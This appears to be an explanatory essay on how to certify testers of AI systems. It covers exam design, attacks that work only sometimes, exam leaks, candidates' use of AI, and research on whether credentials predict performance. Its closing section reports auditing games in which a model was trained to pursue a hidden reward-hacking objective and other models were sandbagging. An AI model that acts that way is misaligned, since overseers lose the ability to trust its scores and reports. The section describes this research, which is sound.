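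Judging how serious a finding is takes a different skill. In OSAI, OffSec fixes the points for each machine in advance, so a candidate can pass without weighing one flaw against another. The bank's tester would have to tell the bank whether to delay the release because the chatbot sometimes reveals a customer's balance. An exam could test this by asking candidates to rank ten findings by seriousness and comparing their rankings with those of experienced testers, provided those testers agree with each other.

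An exam lab is also a safe place to make mistakes. OffSec allows any tool and gives each candidate a separate environment, so a careless attack harms no one else. A tester who attacks the bank's chatbot as carelessly might move real money. A certifier could test for this carelessness by adding a machine that the rules put off limits and failing candidates who attack it. That would be particularly useful where candidates use automated tools, which may move on to a new target before anyone notices.

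These exams are mostly about security. A tester could pass any of them without being able to tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous. GAIPT will cover alignment (whether an AI system does what its developers intend), but GIAC requires only that candidates "be familiar with common alignment issues".

### When the target changes its answers

Because an attack on a language model may fail several times before it works, two candidates who try the same attack can get different marks. If an attack works 30% of the time and candidates have time for three tries, about 66% of those who think of it will succeed, and the rest will lose the points despite having the right idea.

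Examiners face the same difficulty when they check the results. OffSec requires reports to be detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat the attacks by copying and pasting. An examiner who pastes in the prompt from this example has a 70% chance of seeing it fail on a single try, and an 83% chance of seeing it work at least once in five tries. OffSec's exam guide has no rule for attacks that work only sometimes.

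OSAI avoids part of the problem by asking candidates to prove that their attack worked. For example, the domain controller holds a "flag", a piece of secret text that candidates submit to show they got in, so the attack doesn't have to work a second time. But a flag doesn't help when the attack is meant to get harmful advice out of a chatbot, because someone has to judge whether the advice is harmful.

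Certifiers could remove most of the variation by fixing the model's random choices, so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. This would be fairer, but the exam would no longer test whether candidates know to repeat a failed attack. It may be better for certifiers to ask each candidate for their best attack and run it 100 times. If its true success rate is 30%, the measured rate will usually be between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to tell a good attack from a poor one. This takes more computing time and suits attacks that a program can repeat, so it would not work for a long conversation in which the tester adapts to each reply.

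### Tasks that age or leak

A practical exam can become harder without the certifier changing anything. Learn Prompting describes AIRTP+ as testing skills against real AI systems. If a developer updates such a system, an attack that worked in March may fail in June, and the June candidates will need more skill to get the same score.

A certifier can prevent this by running its own copy of a model and never updating it. The exam then stays the same, but gradually becomes a test of attacking a model that nobody uses any more. CompTIA expects to retire the current version of SecAI+ about three years after its launch in February 2026, and a target model that old would be a poor substitute for a new one. The certifier could instead replace the model every few months and run a standard set of attacks on both the old model and the new one. If 12 of 20 attacks work on the old model and only 5 work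 on the new one, the certifier knows it has to adjust the tasks or the pass mark.

Frequent changes also limit the damage when exam material leaks. In August 2020, documents from NCC Group, a British security company, turned up on GitHub and Dropbox. Some described two exams run by CREST, a non-profit that certifies penetration testers and has NCC Group among its member firms. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, one file contained the phrase "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". Immersive Labs' *CREST cancellations expose a wider problem with perception of cyber skills* (2020) reported that CREST suspended both exams to update them and expected this to take three to four weeks.

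CREST's investigation took a year. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that the investigator interviewed 22 people and found 25 files of concern among about 400. On two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees or candidates had broken CREST's rules by discussing its exams or making notes on them. CREST held the company "vicariously responsible" and imposed new security and process requirements, but did not expel it. CREST's chair, who was a director at NCC Group, took no part in the investigation. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (PortSwigger, 2021).

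In its response, NCC Group (2021) stressed that the investigation found no evidence that any of its candidates gained an unfair advantage. This is only mildly reassuring, because more than five years passed between the breaches and the discovery of the files, and a candidate who has read good notes on an exam looks much like one who knows the subject. The case does not show how many people cheated, if anyone did, but it shows that exam notes can exist for years before the certifier finds out.

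Practical exams are especially vulnerable to leaks because they have so few tasks. A leaked multiple-choice question might be worth 1% of the marks, while instructions for one of OSAI's AI machines would be worth 15%. GIAC (2024) forbids candidates to share the scenarios from its hands-on tests, and can revoke their certificates or make them retake an exam. A certifier could also generate a slightly different network for each candidate, with the flaws in different places. Leaked notes would then teach general methods, which candidates are supposed to learn anyway.

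### Candidates with AI assistants

OffSec bans chatbots in most of its exams. It compares using one to getting help from another person, and says candidates would rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves. IT Pro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* reported an early version of the ban. The company said at the time that its best-known exam was meant to test skill in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, "not in automating the process".

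For OSAI, by contrast, OffSec "strongly" encourages candidates to use AI and considers using it well a core part of what the exam assesses. OffSec warns in its exam guide that those who don't use AI will probably find the exam extremely challenging. Under its general ban, OffSec also counts typing exam content into a chatbot as sharing it with a third party. OSAI candidates can hardly avoid doing this if they use an online assistant, so allowing AI may make leaks more likely.

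GIAC is much stricter. It says candidates may bring an armful of printed books and notes, but it prohibits using the internet and online tools during the exam, and its integrity policy specifically forbids copying exam content into sites such as ChatGPT. So although the GOAA certificate is about using AI to attack, any AI that candidates use must be part of the exam itself.

TCM Security, a training and testing company, takes a middle position in *AI Tools and Certification Exams*. Candidates may use AI if they explain in their report where, why and how they used it. They may not use it to generate their answers or replace their own understanding. The rule resembles good professional practice, but it depends on honesty, because a candidate who let an AI system do everything could describe the work as a collaboration.

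The best rule on AI use in an exam depends on what the buyer wants to know. Most testers will have AI at work, and an exam that bans it may fail people who would do the job well and pass people who use AI badly. But a bank may not allow outside testers to send confidential information to an online assistant, in which case a certificate earned with that assistant's help is weaker evidence of how well the tester will do there.

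When an exam allows AI, its pass mark can also lose its meaning as AI improves. Suppose an AI system working alone gets 50 points on an exam with a pass mark of 75. The candidate has to contribute the other 25, which takes skill. If next year's system gets 80 points alone, anyone who can run it will pass. The certifier could not tell from the rising scores whether the candidates or their tools had improved. It could find out by regularly giving the exam to the best available AI systems without human help. Publishing the results would show buyers how much a certified person adds.

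## What cybersecurity credentials have been shown to predict

Certificates for AI testers are too new for anyone to have followed their holders for long, but certificates in computing are much older. *Cybersecurity Certifications Matter* (James and Callen, 2018) traces them to 1989, when the software company Novell could not find enough trained people to support its work. The paper reports "no consensus as to whether certification improves workplace performance". Its own study could not settle the question, because it consisted of interviews with 12 people from the researcher's professional network, mostly about contact between universities and working professionals.

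Studies might also define "better work" by credential holders' pay, course grades, supervisors' ratings, the flaws they find or the breaches their employers suffer. The strongest studies in security use course grades, and they examine aptitude tests for military recruits instead of certificates. The evidence is much weaker for flaws and breaches, the outcomes a bank hiring testers would care about most.

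### Pay and hiring

Most certificate holders say their certificates have helped their careers. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator*, published in June 2026, reports on an online survey of 1,533 security professionals in six countries who held at least one "vendor-neutral" certificate, meaning one not tied to a single company's products. Of those surveyed, 67% said such certificates had raised their pay, 65% said the certificates had helped them qualify for a promotion or higher-level role, and 58% said the certificates had helped them get a job with another employer.

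ISC2 surveyed only certificate holders, so the results cannot show how many would have got the same raises without a certificate. The holders cannot know this either, since someone who passed an exam in March and got a raise in June may credit the exam when the employer was raising everyone's pay. The survey required at least a year's experience in security, which excluded anyone who earned a certificate and never found a job in the field. Of the employed respondents, 91% were managers, and ISC2 acknowledges that the findings do not represent the wider profession. ISC2 also issues certificates, so it benefits from favourable answers.

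Even if every answer is accurate, higher pay mainly shows that employers value certificates. If every employer rejected applicants without one, certified people would earn more even if the exam passed candidates at random. James and Callen cite earlier research in which hiring managers viewed certified candidates as more productive, but that finding reflects the managers' opinions rather than a measurement of the candidates' work.

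A certifier could find out how much of certificate holders' extra pay comes from the certificate itself by comparing people who just passed the exam with people who just failed. The two groups are almost equally competent on average, so if those who passed earn much more a year later, employers are paying for the certificate. To learn whether the exam predicts good work, the certifier would have to compare the work of people across the whole range of scores.

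### What holders think of their certificates

In ISC2's survey, 70% of holders said vendor-neutral certificates had expanded their technical or professional knowledge, and the same share said they had gained credibility or trust among colleagues, employers or clients. Only 47% strongly agreed that the benefits had justified the time, effort and money, though another 38% somewhat agreed.

People plausibly learn by studying for an exam, but that is little evidence that the exam distinguishes skilled candidates from unskilled ones. A candidate who studies hard and fails may learn as much as one who passes. Credential holders also find it hard to judge their own competence, because mistakes in their job often stay hidden. For example, if a tester misses a flaw and nobody else finds it, the tester will remember the test as a success.

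In the text of ISC2's report, 69% of holders said that vendor-neutral certificates had improved their ability to "complete roles or projects", but the accompanying chart has "compete for roles or projects". The chart is probably right and the text a typing error, since people don't usually speak of completing a role. If so, the 69% describes success in the job market rather than the quality of work.

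ISC2 also asked certificate holders what they look for when choosing a certificate. The most common answer was recognition by employers, at 36%, while 22% looked for a hands-on component. Certifiers therefore have little incentive to offer practical exams, which cost more to create and run. An exam that gave employers more information about candidates might attract few extra candidates until employers started asking for it.

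One of James and Callen's interviewees recalled the "paper certs" of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which people earned by memorising material without gaining the skills for the job. This is a single recollection, but it shows why certificate holders' opinions establish little about their skills. Someone who had memorised the answers could truthfully say in a survey that the certificate had increased their knowledge, credibility and salary.

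### Grades in training

Armed forces are better placed to study what tests predict, because they test and train large numbers of recruits and keep the records. Their aptitude tests are meant to identify who will learn a job quickly, whereas a certificate is meant to show that the holder can already do it.

*Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test* (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014) describes the US Air Force's Cyber Test, which covers networks, computer operations, security and programming. In the main study, 1,127 trainees took the test at the start of eight Air Force and Navy technical courses. The correlation between their scores and their final grades averaged 0.37, ranging from 0.15 on the course for network intelligence analysts to 0.46 on one for computer systems operators.

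This is a respectable result for a short test, but the armed forces already had a slightly better predictor. Their general test of verbal and mathematical ability, which they use to decide who may enlist, correlated with the same grades at 0.41. Adding the Cyber Test raised the correlation by about 0.05. Together, the two tests accounted for roughly 21% of the variation in grades (the square of the correlation), compared with 17% for the general test alone.

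A small gain can still be useful when so many people take the test. *Cyber Test Development* (Koch, Trippe and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86,623 applicants answered experimental questions for the test in under two years. But a certifier whose security exam added this little to a test of vocabulary and arithmetic would need to justify using the exam.

Trippe and colleagues see knowledge tests of this kind partly as indirect measures of interest and motivation. A recruit who already knows how to set up a home network has probably enjoyed learning about computers, and is likely to study harder on the course. They write that the tests are not intended to certify anyone's level of skill. When candidates have bought a preparation course and memorised its contents, their knowledge may predict success for a different reason, or not at all.

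### Range restriction

The US correlations understate how well the tests would sort a wider group, because the weakest applicants never got onto the courses. This problem, called range restriction, occurs when the people in a study have a narrower range of scores than the people the test is meant to sort.

Suppose exam scores correlate at 0.40 with the quality of candidates' later work, and a bank hires only people from the better-scoring half. The people it hires have fairly similar scores, so differences in their work will depend more on other things, such as diligence or luck. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the correlation among those hired will be only about 0.25. A study of certificate holders has the same problem because it leaves out everyone who failed the exam.

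Researchers can estimate the correlation in the wider group if they know how much selection has narrowed the scores. Let *r* be the correlation among the people selected, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by that among the people selected. If the employer selected people directly on their scores, the estimated correlation for all applicants is

*R* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

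Trippe and colleagues used a more elaborate correction that handles several tests at once. It raised the Cyber Test's average correlation from 0.37 to 0.64 and the general test's from 0.41 to 0.73. After this correction, the Cyber Test added only about 0.02 to the general test.

*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) shows how much can depend on the correction. The Swedish Armed Forces gave a new test to 62 conscripts being considered for training as cyber soldiers. The test had 36 questions on computer knowledge and 38 on abilities such as reasoning and spotting errors. The armed forces selected 30 of the conscripts, partly on their results, and 27 finished the training.

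Among those 27, average course scores correlated at 0.52 with the new test and at 0.22 with Sweden's general ability test for conscripts. But the armed forces had admitted only people who did very well on the general test, so scores on it varied 2.25 times as much among all conscripts as among the 27. Correcting for this difference with the formula raises the general test's correlation from 0.22 to 0.45.

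Most conscripts had never taken the new test, so the researchers could not correct its result with the same confidence. They tried several assumptions about how much selection had narrowed the scores, under which the new test accounted for between 27% and 66% of the variation in course scores. The uncorrected estimate is also imprecise, because it is based on only 27 people. By the usual formula, the true correlation in a group like this one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.75.

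On the Swedish test, the ability questions correlated with course scores at 0.61 and the knowledge questions at only 0.12. This suggests that certificates, whose exams mostly test knowledge, may be poor predictors of performance, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The courses also taught the conscripts much of what they needed to know, which would tend to remove any advantage from prior knowledge. The researchers suggest that the knowledge questions might better predict supervisors' ratings or performance in security exercises.

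The test's reliability also depended on how the researchers measured it. They estimated it at 0.79 for the knowledge half and 0.86 for the ability half, based on a single sitting. When the 27 conscripts took the same test again about 15 months later, their two overall scores correlated at only 0.60. Training in between may have changed how they ranked against each other, and the researchers think that guessing and outside factors such as sleep also contributed.

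### Why a course grade is not job performance

Course grades depend partly on tests. A recruit who does well on a written test in January may also do well on a written exam in June because they read quickly and stay calm in exams. Neither skill helps much when a tester has to decide whether to spend another hour investigating a chatbot's strange reply.

Courses, like exams, leave out some of the hardest parts of the job, such as deciding when to stop looking for flaws. Course scores in Sweden also included some assignments that conscripts did together, so a strong partner could have raised a weak student's score.

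The Swedish researchers planned to follow the conscripts through selection, training and service, but had data only on selection and training. They wrote that their courses depended heavily on general intelligence, which would favour the ability questions. Koch and colleagues describe the US Cyber Test as a predictor of success in entry-level training. These studies do not show that either test predicts who will protect a network well, but they do show that a security test's makers can publish sample sizes, reliability figures and correlations with a later result. None of the five issuers compared earlier publishes these on its exam pages.

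### Supervisors' ratings

Supervisors see people at work, so their ratings are closer than grades to what a buyer wants to know. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* summarises a 2019 study by Dreibelbis that compared 12 measures with supervisors' ratings of 139 people in various security jobs. The ratings correlated at 0.32 with an orientation towards learning, 0.30 with conscientiousness, 0.29 with problem-solving and 0.23 with error detection. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings.

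Technical knowledge may still be useful. With 139 people, a correlation has to be about 0.17 to meet the usual standard for significance, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The people rated also already had security jobs, and employers had presumably turned away applicants who knew very little. Finally, supervisors can easily see whether someone is conscientious, but they may not know which flaws that person missed.

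Industrial psychologists have far more data on other occupations. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare a well-known 1998 summary of this research with their own 2022 re-estimates. Each figure below is an estimated correlation with overall job performance. The last column shows the value the correlation should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

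| What the employer measures | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in nine out of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Many of the estimates fell because earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the accepted version of the paper with the re-estimates, explains the mistake. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants, so a large correction makes sense. But about 80% of the studies tested people whom the employer had already hired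 in some other way, such as by interview. Interview results correlate only modestly with test scores, so hiring by interview hardly narrows the range of scores, and the standard deviation usually stays above 90% of its original value.

Earlier researchers had applied the large corrections from studies of the first kind to both kinds. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction when there is no sound basis for estimating the restriction. Their criticism applies less to the two military studies, because both armed forces had selected recruits on their general tests. It is still a good reason to distrust a certifier that reports only a corrected figure.

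In the table, the job-knowledge test is the closest to a multiple-choice certification exam, and the work sample, in which an applicant does part of the job, is the closest to a practical one. Knowledge tests now have the higher average, but the two averages are fairly close and vary from job to job. They are too weak a basis for choosing between the two kinds of exam for AI testers, whose job the research did not cover.

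A correlation of 0.40 between exam scores and job performance is useful, but employers who rely on the exam can still make many bad hires. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, someone in the top half on the exam has about a 63% chance of being in the top half at work. A certificate gives the buyer less information than the score, because it shows only that the holder passed. If half the candidates pass, the correlation with performance falls from 0.40 for the score to about 0.32 for the certificate.

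ISC2 will require four years of relevant paid experience for its AI certificate, but the estimated correlation between experience and performance is only 0.07. At that correlation, someone in the more experienced half of a group has a 52% chance of being in the better-performing half. Most people in such studies already have some experience, and the first year in a job probably teaches more than the tenth, so the estimate doesn't show that beginners perform as well as experienced people. But it gives little reason to expect a tester with eight years' experience to outperform one with four.

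A bank can also assess applicants itself with a structured interview, asking everyone the same job-related questions and scoring the answers in the same way. Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews predict job performance at least as well as job-knowledge tests do. Their calculations also show that employers usually predict performance better by combining several measures, so the bank could sensibly use both a certificate and an interview.

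### Flaws found

Counting the flaws that people find is a more direct test of their skill. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report flaws.

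The experiment's main findings are about experience and do not compare certified with uncertified developers. The experiment was also small. A study of 30 people will fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 almost two times in three, so experience may help more than the result suggests. Reviewing code also differs from attacking a running system, and AI testers often cannot see the code or the model's internal workings.

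In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 code reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that let one through, using 18 features of the reviews. The reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system, where developers check each other's changes before accepting them. Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw.

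Experienced reviewers may have done worse because projects sent them the hardest changes. Very active reviewers may also have had less time for each change. The result therefore does not show that experience makes reviewers worse. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers missed more flaws when a change affected more directories, and caught more when the review took longer. Their statistical model accounted for several such features, but may not have accounted for everything that makes a change difficult.

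The study also found that reviewers more often missed flaws that required running the program or understanding a larger part of it than flaws they could recognise from a few lines of code, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size. An exam of short, self-contained questions could therefore overstate how well a candidate would do on a real system. Similarly, a test that uses only single prompts might overstate the ability of an AI tester who has never attacked a chatbot over a long conversation.

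Years of work may be a poor measure of relevant experience. Votipka compared how experts and non-experts look for vulnerabilities and found that both followed the same process but drew on different varieties of security experience. If so, a tester who has attacked ten kinds of system may do better than one who has spent ten years on a single kind. A certifier could ask candidates what they have tested as well as how long they have worked.

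A client's instructions can also affect what testers find. In a later online experiment with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. If certified testers get clearer instructions than other testers, perhaps because their clients take security more seriously, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for the effect of the certificate.

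### Breaches

A buyer ultimately wants fewer serious failures, and at least one study has tried to link certificates directly to these. For *Examining the Level of Educational Factors on Reducing Data Security Breaches*, Ukpere and Brown (2018) sent a questionnaire through an online survey company to 434 information security managers in Illinois, and 101 replied. Respondents reported how many security certificates they had completed and how many data breaches their organisations had suffered between 2012 and 2017.

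Ukpere and Brown conclude that managers with more certificates had a greater reduction in breaches. But their results table gives a positive correlation of 0.315 between certificates and the "number of data security breaches". If the table is right, managers with more certificates tended to work for organisations with more breaches, which contradicts the conclusion. The article also does not explain how a single count covering five years became a measure of reduction, which would require counts from at least two periods.

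Other parts of the analysis are also confused. Ukpere and Brown say in the same sentence that they accepted the null hypotheses, which would normally mean they had found no relationship, and that significant relationships exist. They also call the effect of experience significant, although its correlation was only 0.115 and its *p*-value was about 0.25, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study therefore provides no usable evidence that certificates prevent or cause breaches.

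If the table is right and certified managers do work where there are more breaches, there are several harmless explanations. For example, an organisation that has just suffered a breach may hire a certified manager or send its existing one on courses. The survey could not detect this because it did not compare the dates of the breaches and certificates. A manager who earned three certificates in 2016 would count as highly certified even if all the breaches happened in 2013.

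Organisation size could also explain the result. For example, a large company might suffer ten breaches with an uncertified manager and five with a certified one, while a small company might suffer two and one respectively. If only the large companies hired certified managers, certified managers would report five breaches each and uncertified managers two. Certified managers would appear to have more than twice as many breaches, although in this example certification halves the number at companies of either size.

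Reporting is also a problem because an organisation can only count the breaches it notices. If a skilled manager detects eight of ten breaches and a less skilled one detects three of ten, the skilled manager will look far worse in a survey. Managers may also be reluctant to admit to breaches, even anonymously. Medical researchers can compare doctors' exam scores with their patients' deaths, which are much harder to overlook than breaches.

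These biases can also make certificates look more effective than they are. If the survey had clearly shown fewer breaches at organisations with certified managers, the reason might have been that well-run organisations both pay for certificates and install updates promptly. A better study would record when each manager earned each certificate and compare organisations of similar size before and after. It would still be about managers, who control budgets and policies, so the results might not apply to the testers they hire.

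### Missing evidence and evidence of no effect

None of these studies compared certified penetration testers with uncertified ones, and none tested whether a credential predicts success in testing AI systems. The value of such credentials is therefore unknown.

Small studies can obscure this distinction. Suppose certified testers find 60% of the flaws in a system on average and uncertified testers find 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each group. A study with 15 testers per group would detect this 10-point difference only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it would report no significant difference, and a careless reader would conclude that the certificate was worthless. The study would need about 64 testers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A much larger study that found the two groups within one or two percentage points of each other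 would be good evidence that the certificate has no useful effect.

Until someone does such a study, research on other occupations gives some reason to expect a modest benefit from a well-made exam. Job-knowledge tests predict performance to some degree in most settings, and security is unlikely to be a complete exception. But that research does not cover exams with leaked questions or content that does not match the job. AI testing also changes faster than most work, so the benefit may shrink sooner after the exam.

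A large testing company that employs both certified and uncertified testers could use its own staff to start studying whether credentials predict performance. It would have to give the testers the same system, instructions and time, and it would need their exam scores, including those of people who failed. It could not just use its clients' systems, because nobody knows how many flaws those contain.

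## Testing the testers on planted flaws

The testing company could solve this problem by planting the flaws itself. It might make forty copies of the bank's chatbot, put one flaw into each of twenty, leave the other twenty unchanged, and mix them up so that neither the testers nor their supervisors know which is which. Each tester reports which copies have a flaw and what it is, and the company checks the reports against its list. A tester's detection rate is the share of planted flaws they find.

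The clean copies expose testers who report a flaw in every copy and would otherwise get full marks. A milder version of this habit may have raised some scores in the 30-developer code review. False alarms waste the client's time, and after a few, the bank's developers may stop reading the reports carefully. If the company allows at most three false alarms on the twenty clean copies, a tester who wrongly flags 10% of clean systems has an 87% chance of staying within the limit, while one who wrongly flags 30% has only an 11% chance.

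Some exams also combine the two results in a single score. The American Welding Society (AWS) describes an exam for weld inspectors that uses the formula *R* = ½(1 + *D* − *F*), where *D* is the candidate's detection rating and *F* is the rating for false indications. Candidates need an *R* of at least 0.90, a *D* of at least 0.87 and an *F* of no more than 0.15. A candidate with a *D* of 0.90 and an *F* of 0.15 meets the limits for *D* and *F* but fails because *R* is only 0.875. With the same *F*, a candidate needs a *D* of at least 0.95 to pass.

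### How many flaws an exam needs

In pipe and weld inspection, people often quote the size of flaw that a method detects 90% of the time, established with 95% confidence. *Appendix B for DTPH56 07 T000002 Final Report*, from the US pipeline regulator PHMSA, calls this the most quoted parameter in the literature. A certifier could hold AI testers to the same standard. The smallest exam that meets it has 29 planted flaws, and the candidate must find all of them. Someone with a detection rate of exactly 90% would do so with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, and anyone with a lower rate would do so less often. A perfect result is therefore good evidence that the tester's rate is above 90%. With 28 flaws the probability is about 0.052, slightly above the 0.05 that 95% confidence allows.

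A tester with a true detection rate of 95% would find all 29 flaws only 23% of the time, so the certifier would turn away more than three-quarters of such testers. The certifier could allow one miss and keep the same confidence, but the exam would then need 46 flaws.

A certifier that only wants to keep out weak testers can use a smaller exam. Take one with 20 flaws and a pass mark of 15. If *p* is the tester's detection rate, the chance of finding exactly *k* flaws is

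C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws out of 20. Adding up the results for 15 to 20 flaws gives the chance of passing. It is about 80% for a tester with a detection rate of 80%, 42% for one with a rate of 70%, and 13% for one with a rate of 60%.

These calculations assume that the flaws are independent, so that finding one does not make a tester more likely to find another. An exam for AI testers could easily break this assumption. Twenty flaws might be five jailbreaks with four variants each, and a tester who knows a jailbreak would find all four. In that extreme case, the exam gives about as much information as one with five flaws, and the tester with a 60% detection rate passes 34% of the time instead of 13%.

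The calculations also assume that all the flaws are equally hard to find. A tester might find 95% of obvious flaws but only 20% of subtle ones. On an exam with 16 obvious flaws and 4 subtle ones, this person would find 16 on average and probably pass. On an exam with 4 obvious flaws and 16 subtle ones, the same person would find about 7. A detection rate therefore means little unless the certifier says what kinds of flaws it applies to.

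### Blind tests for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear plants in the United States have used such tests for decades. Inspectors look for cracks in a plant's welds by sending ultrasound through the metal and interpreting the echoes. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry at first relied on detailed rules for inspections and on certificates from inspectors' own employers. Most inspectors had to pass written exams and a practical exam to get a certificate.

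In experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, inspection teams examined metal whose flaws the researchers knew, and did worse than experts had expected. One group of researchers then trained teams in an improved procedure, but a further blind test found that the training had little effect on their performance. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published rules for blind qualification tests in 1989.

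The designers first considered a test big enough to measure each inspector's detection rate, but it would have needed a great many metal samples. They chose a cheaper test that screens out poor inspectors and also limits false alarms. Cumblidge and D’Agostino, in *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*, give the formula behind the pass marks, which is the same as the one above. It produces these chances of passing three versions of the test:

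| Inspector's detection rate | Must find 5 of 5 | Must find 8 of 10 | Must find 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 60% | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| 70% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| 80% | 33% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 59% | 93% | Over 99% |

All three versions fail nearly everyone who finds only half the flaws, but the five-flaw version also fails 41% of good inspectors with a detection rate of 90%. The designers rejected a pass mark of 4 out of 5 because it would let too many poor inspectors through. By the formula, someone with a 50% detection rate would pass 19% of the time.

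Many experienced inspectors fail these tests the first time. In results from 2011 to 2014, between 48% and 82% of candidates passed on their first attempt, depending on the type of weld and equipment. *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, reviewed blind tests in several industries and found that experienced, certified staff rarely had a first-time pass rate above 50%. An inspector's older certificate was evidently a poor guarantee of passing a blind test, though it may still have been worth something, since uncertified people might have done even worse.

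The inspectors' skill is harder to work out. If half of them pass a test that requires finding 8 of 10 flaws, they might all have a detection rate of 74%, or half might find every flaw and the other half almost none. Retakes help distinguish these cases. After three attempts, 87.5% of the first group would have passed, but still only 50% of the second. On one test for cracks in stainless steel, 63% of the inspectors passed the first time and 82% passed within three attempts. If they had all been equally skilled and had kept trying, about 95% would have passed. Their skills therefore probably differ, although some who failed never retook the test.

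Cumblidge and D’Agostino estimate that inspectors find roughly 75–85% of flaws under laboratory conditions. They consider this a cautious estimate, partly because some candidates fail only for raising false alarms. But they had no figures on false alarms, and often did not know how many flaws a test contained, in which case they assumed ten.

Inspectors must retake one of the tests every three years. NRC staff expected them to do better than newcomers, because the first test should have removed the weakest candidates. But 57% of those retaking it with manual equipment passed on the first attempt, compared with 63% of newcomers. Cumblidge and D'Agostino conclude that this does not cast doubt on the inspectors' earlier work. According to the table, an inspector with a steady detection rate of 80% would fail the ten-flaw test about a third of the time and pass two in a row only 46% of the time.

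By the same reasoning, a pass is weaker evidence of skill, and retakes weaken it further. The nuclear industry allows three attempts a year, which was not part of the original design. An inspector who finds only half of all flaws has about a 16% chance of passing at least one of three ten-flaw tests.

### From the test to the job

Cumblidge and D'Agostino write that nobody can measure inspectors' skill directly in working plants, because nobody knows the true state of the welds and too few of them are cracked. Missed flaws are sometimes discovered later. In 2012, inspectors at the North Anna plant in Virginia missed several cracks in a steam generator weld. Workers later machined the weld's outer surface and saw water leaking from it. Two cracks went right through the metal, and further tests brought the total to five, according to *Evaluation of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to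 Detect Flaws* (2012), a report by PNNL, a US government laboratory.

EPRI notes that the inspection had followed the rules for blind-tested inspections. But the weld had a pronounced taper on the outside, and none of the samples in the blind tests had that shape, according to PNNL's *Final Assessment of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (2014). Inspectors who had passed the tests on simpler shapes had therefore not shown that they could find cracks in a weld like this one. Similarly, an AI tester who has passed a test on text chatbots has not shown that they can find flaws in a voice assistant.

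Test samples can also be too clean. Real welds contain harmless irregularities left over from manufacture, which also produce echoes. The NRC says that industry protocols keep these out of the parts of a test block that contain cracks, or even remove them, so candidates don't have to tell a crack from a harmless irregularity right next to it. The NRC's slide deck *Notable Failures in Nondestructive Testing* still describes inspections as highly reliable when inspectors use a qualified procedure properly, but adds that reliability falls sharply when they depart from the procedure and that even qualified procedures can miss flaws.

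One study compared test results with field results. Twelve qualified analysts examined electrical readings from 818 steam generator tubes under test conditions, and two others examined them in the field. EPRI reports that the two sets of detection rates were almost equal and had a correlation of 0.999. But the study compared average detection rates for seven signal strengths, so the correlation mainly shows that signals that are hard to spot in a test are also hard to spot in the field. Because different people did the two jobs, the study cannot show whether an analyst who does well in the test also does well in the field.

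This is easier to check in medicine. Radiologists who read mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, can practise or take tests on old images from women whose later history shows whether they had cancer. Many of the cancers that radiologists miss at work are also found later, so a screening programme can compare a radiologist's test results with their results at work. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will read about 30 from women with cancer. That is enough for a rough estimate of the radiologist's detection rate, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

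Even in radiology, test conditions differ from normal work. Test sets need a much higher proportion of cancers, or they would take weeks to complete. A radiologist who knows that a third of the images show cancer may look at each one more suspiciously than when only 6 in 1,000 do.

### Hidden behaviours in AI models

AI researchers have started to plant flaws in language models. In 2025, Anthropic ran an "auditing game", in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting faults in the way training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In another game, teams tried to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately performing below their ability), but talking to the models was not enough.

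Anthropic's game shows that people can find a hidden objective, but it would make a poor exam. There was only one flaw to find, so each team scored either one or zero. Three of the four teams succeeded, so the true success rate of such teams could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. A team's success also doesn't show which members contributed to it, and the game can't be reused with anyone who has learned the answer.

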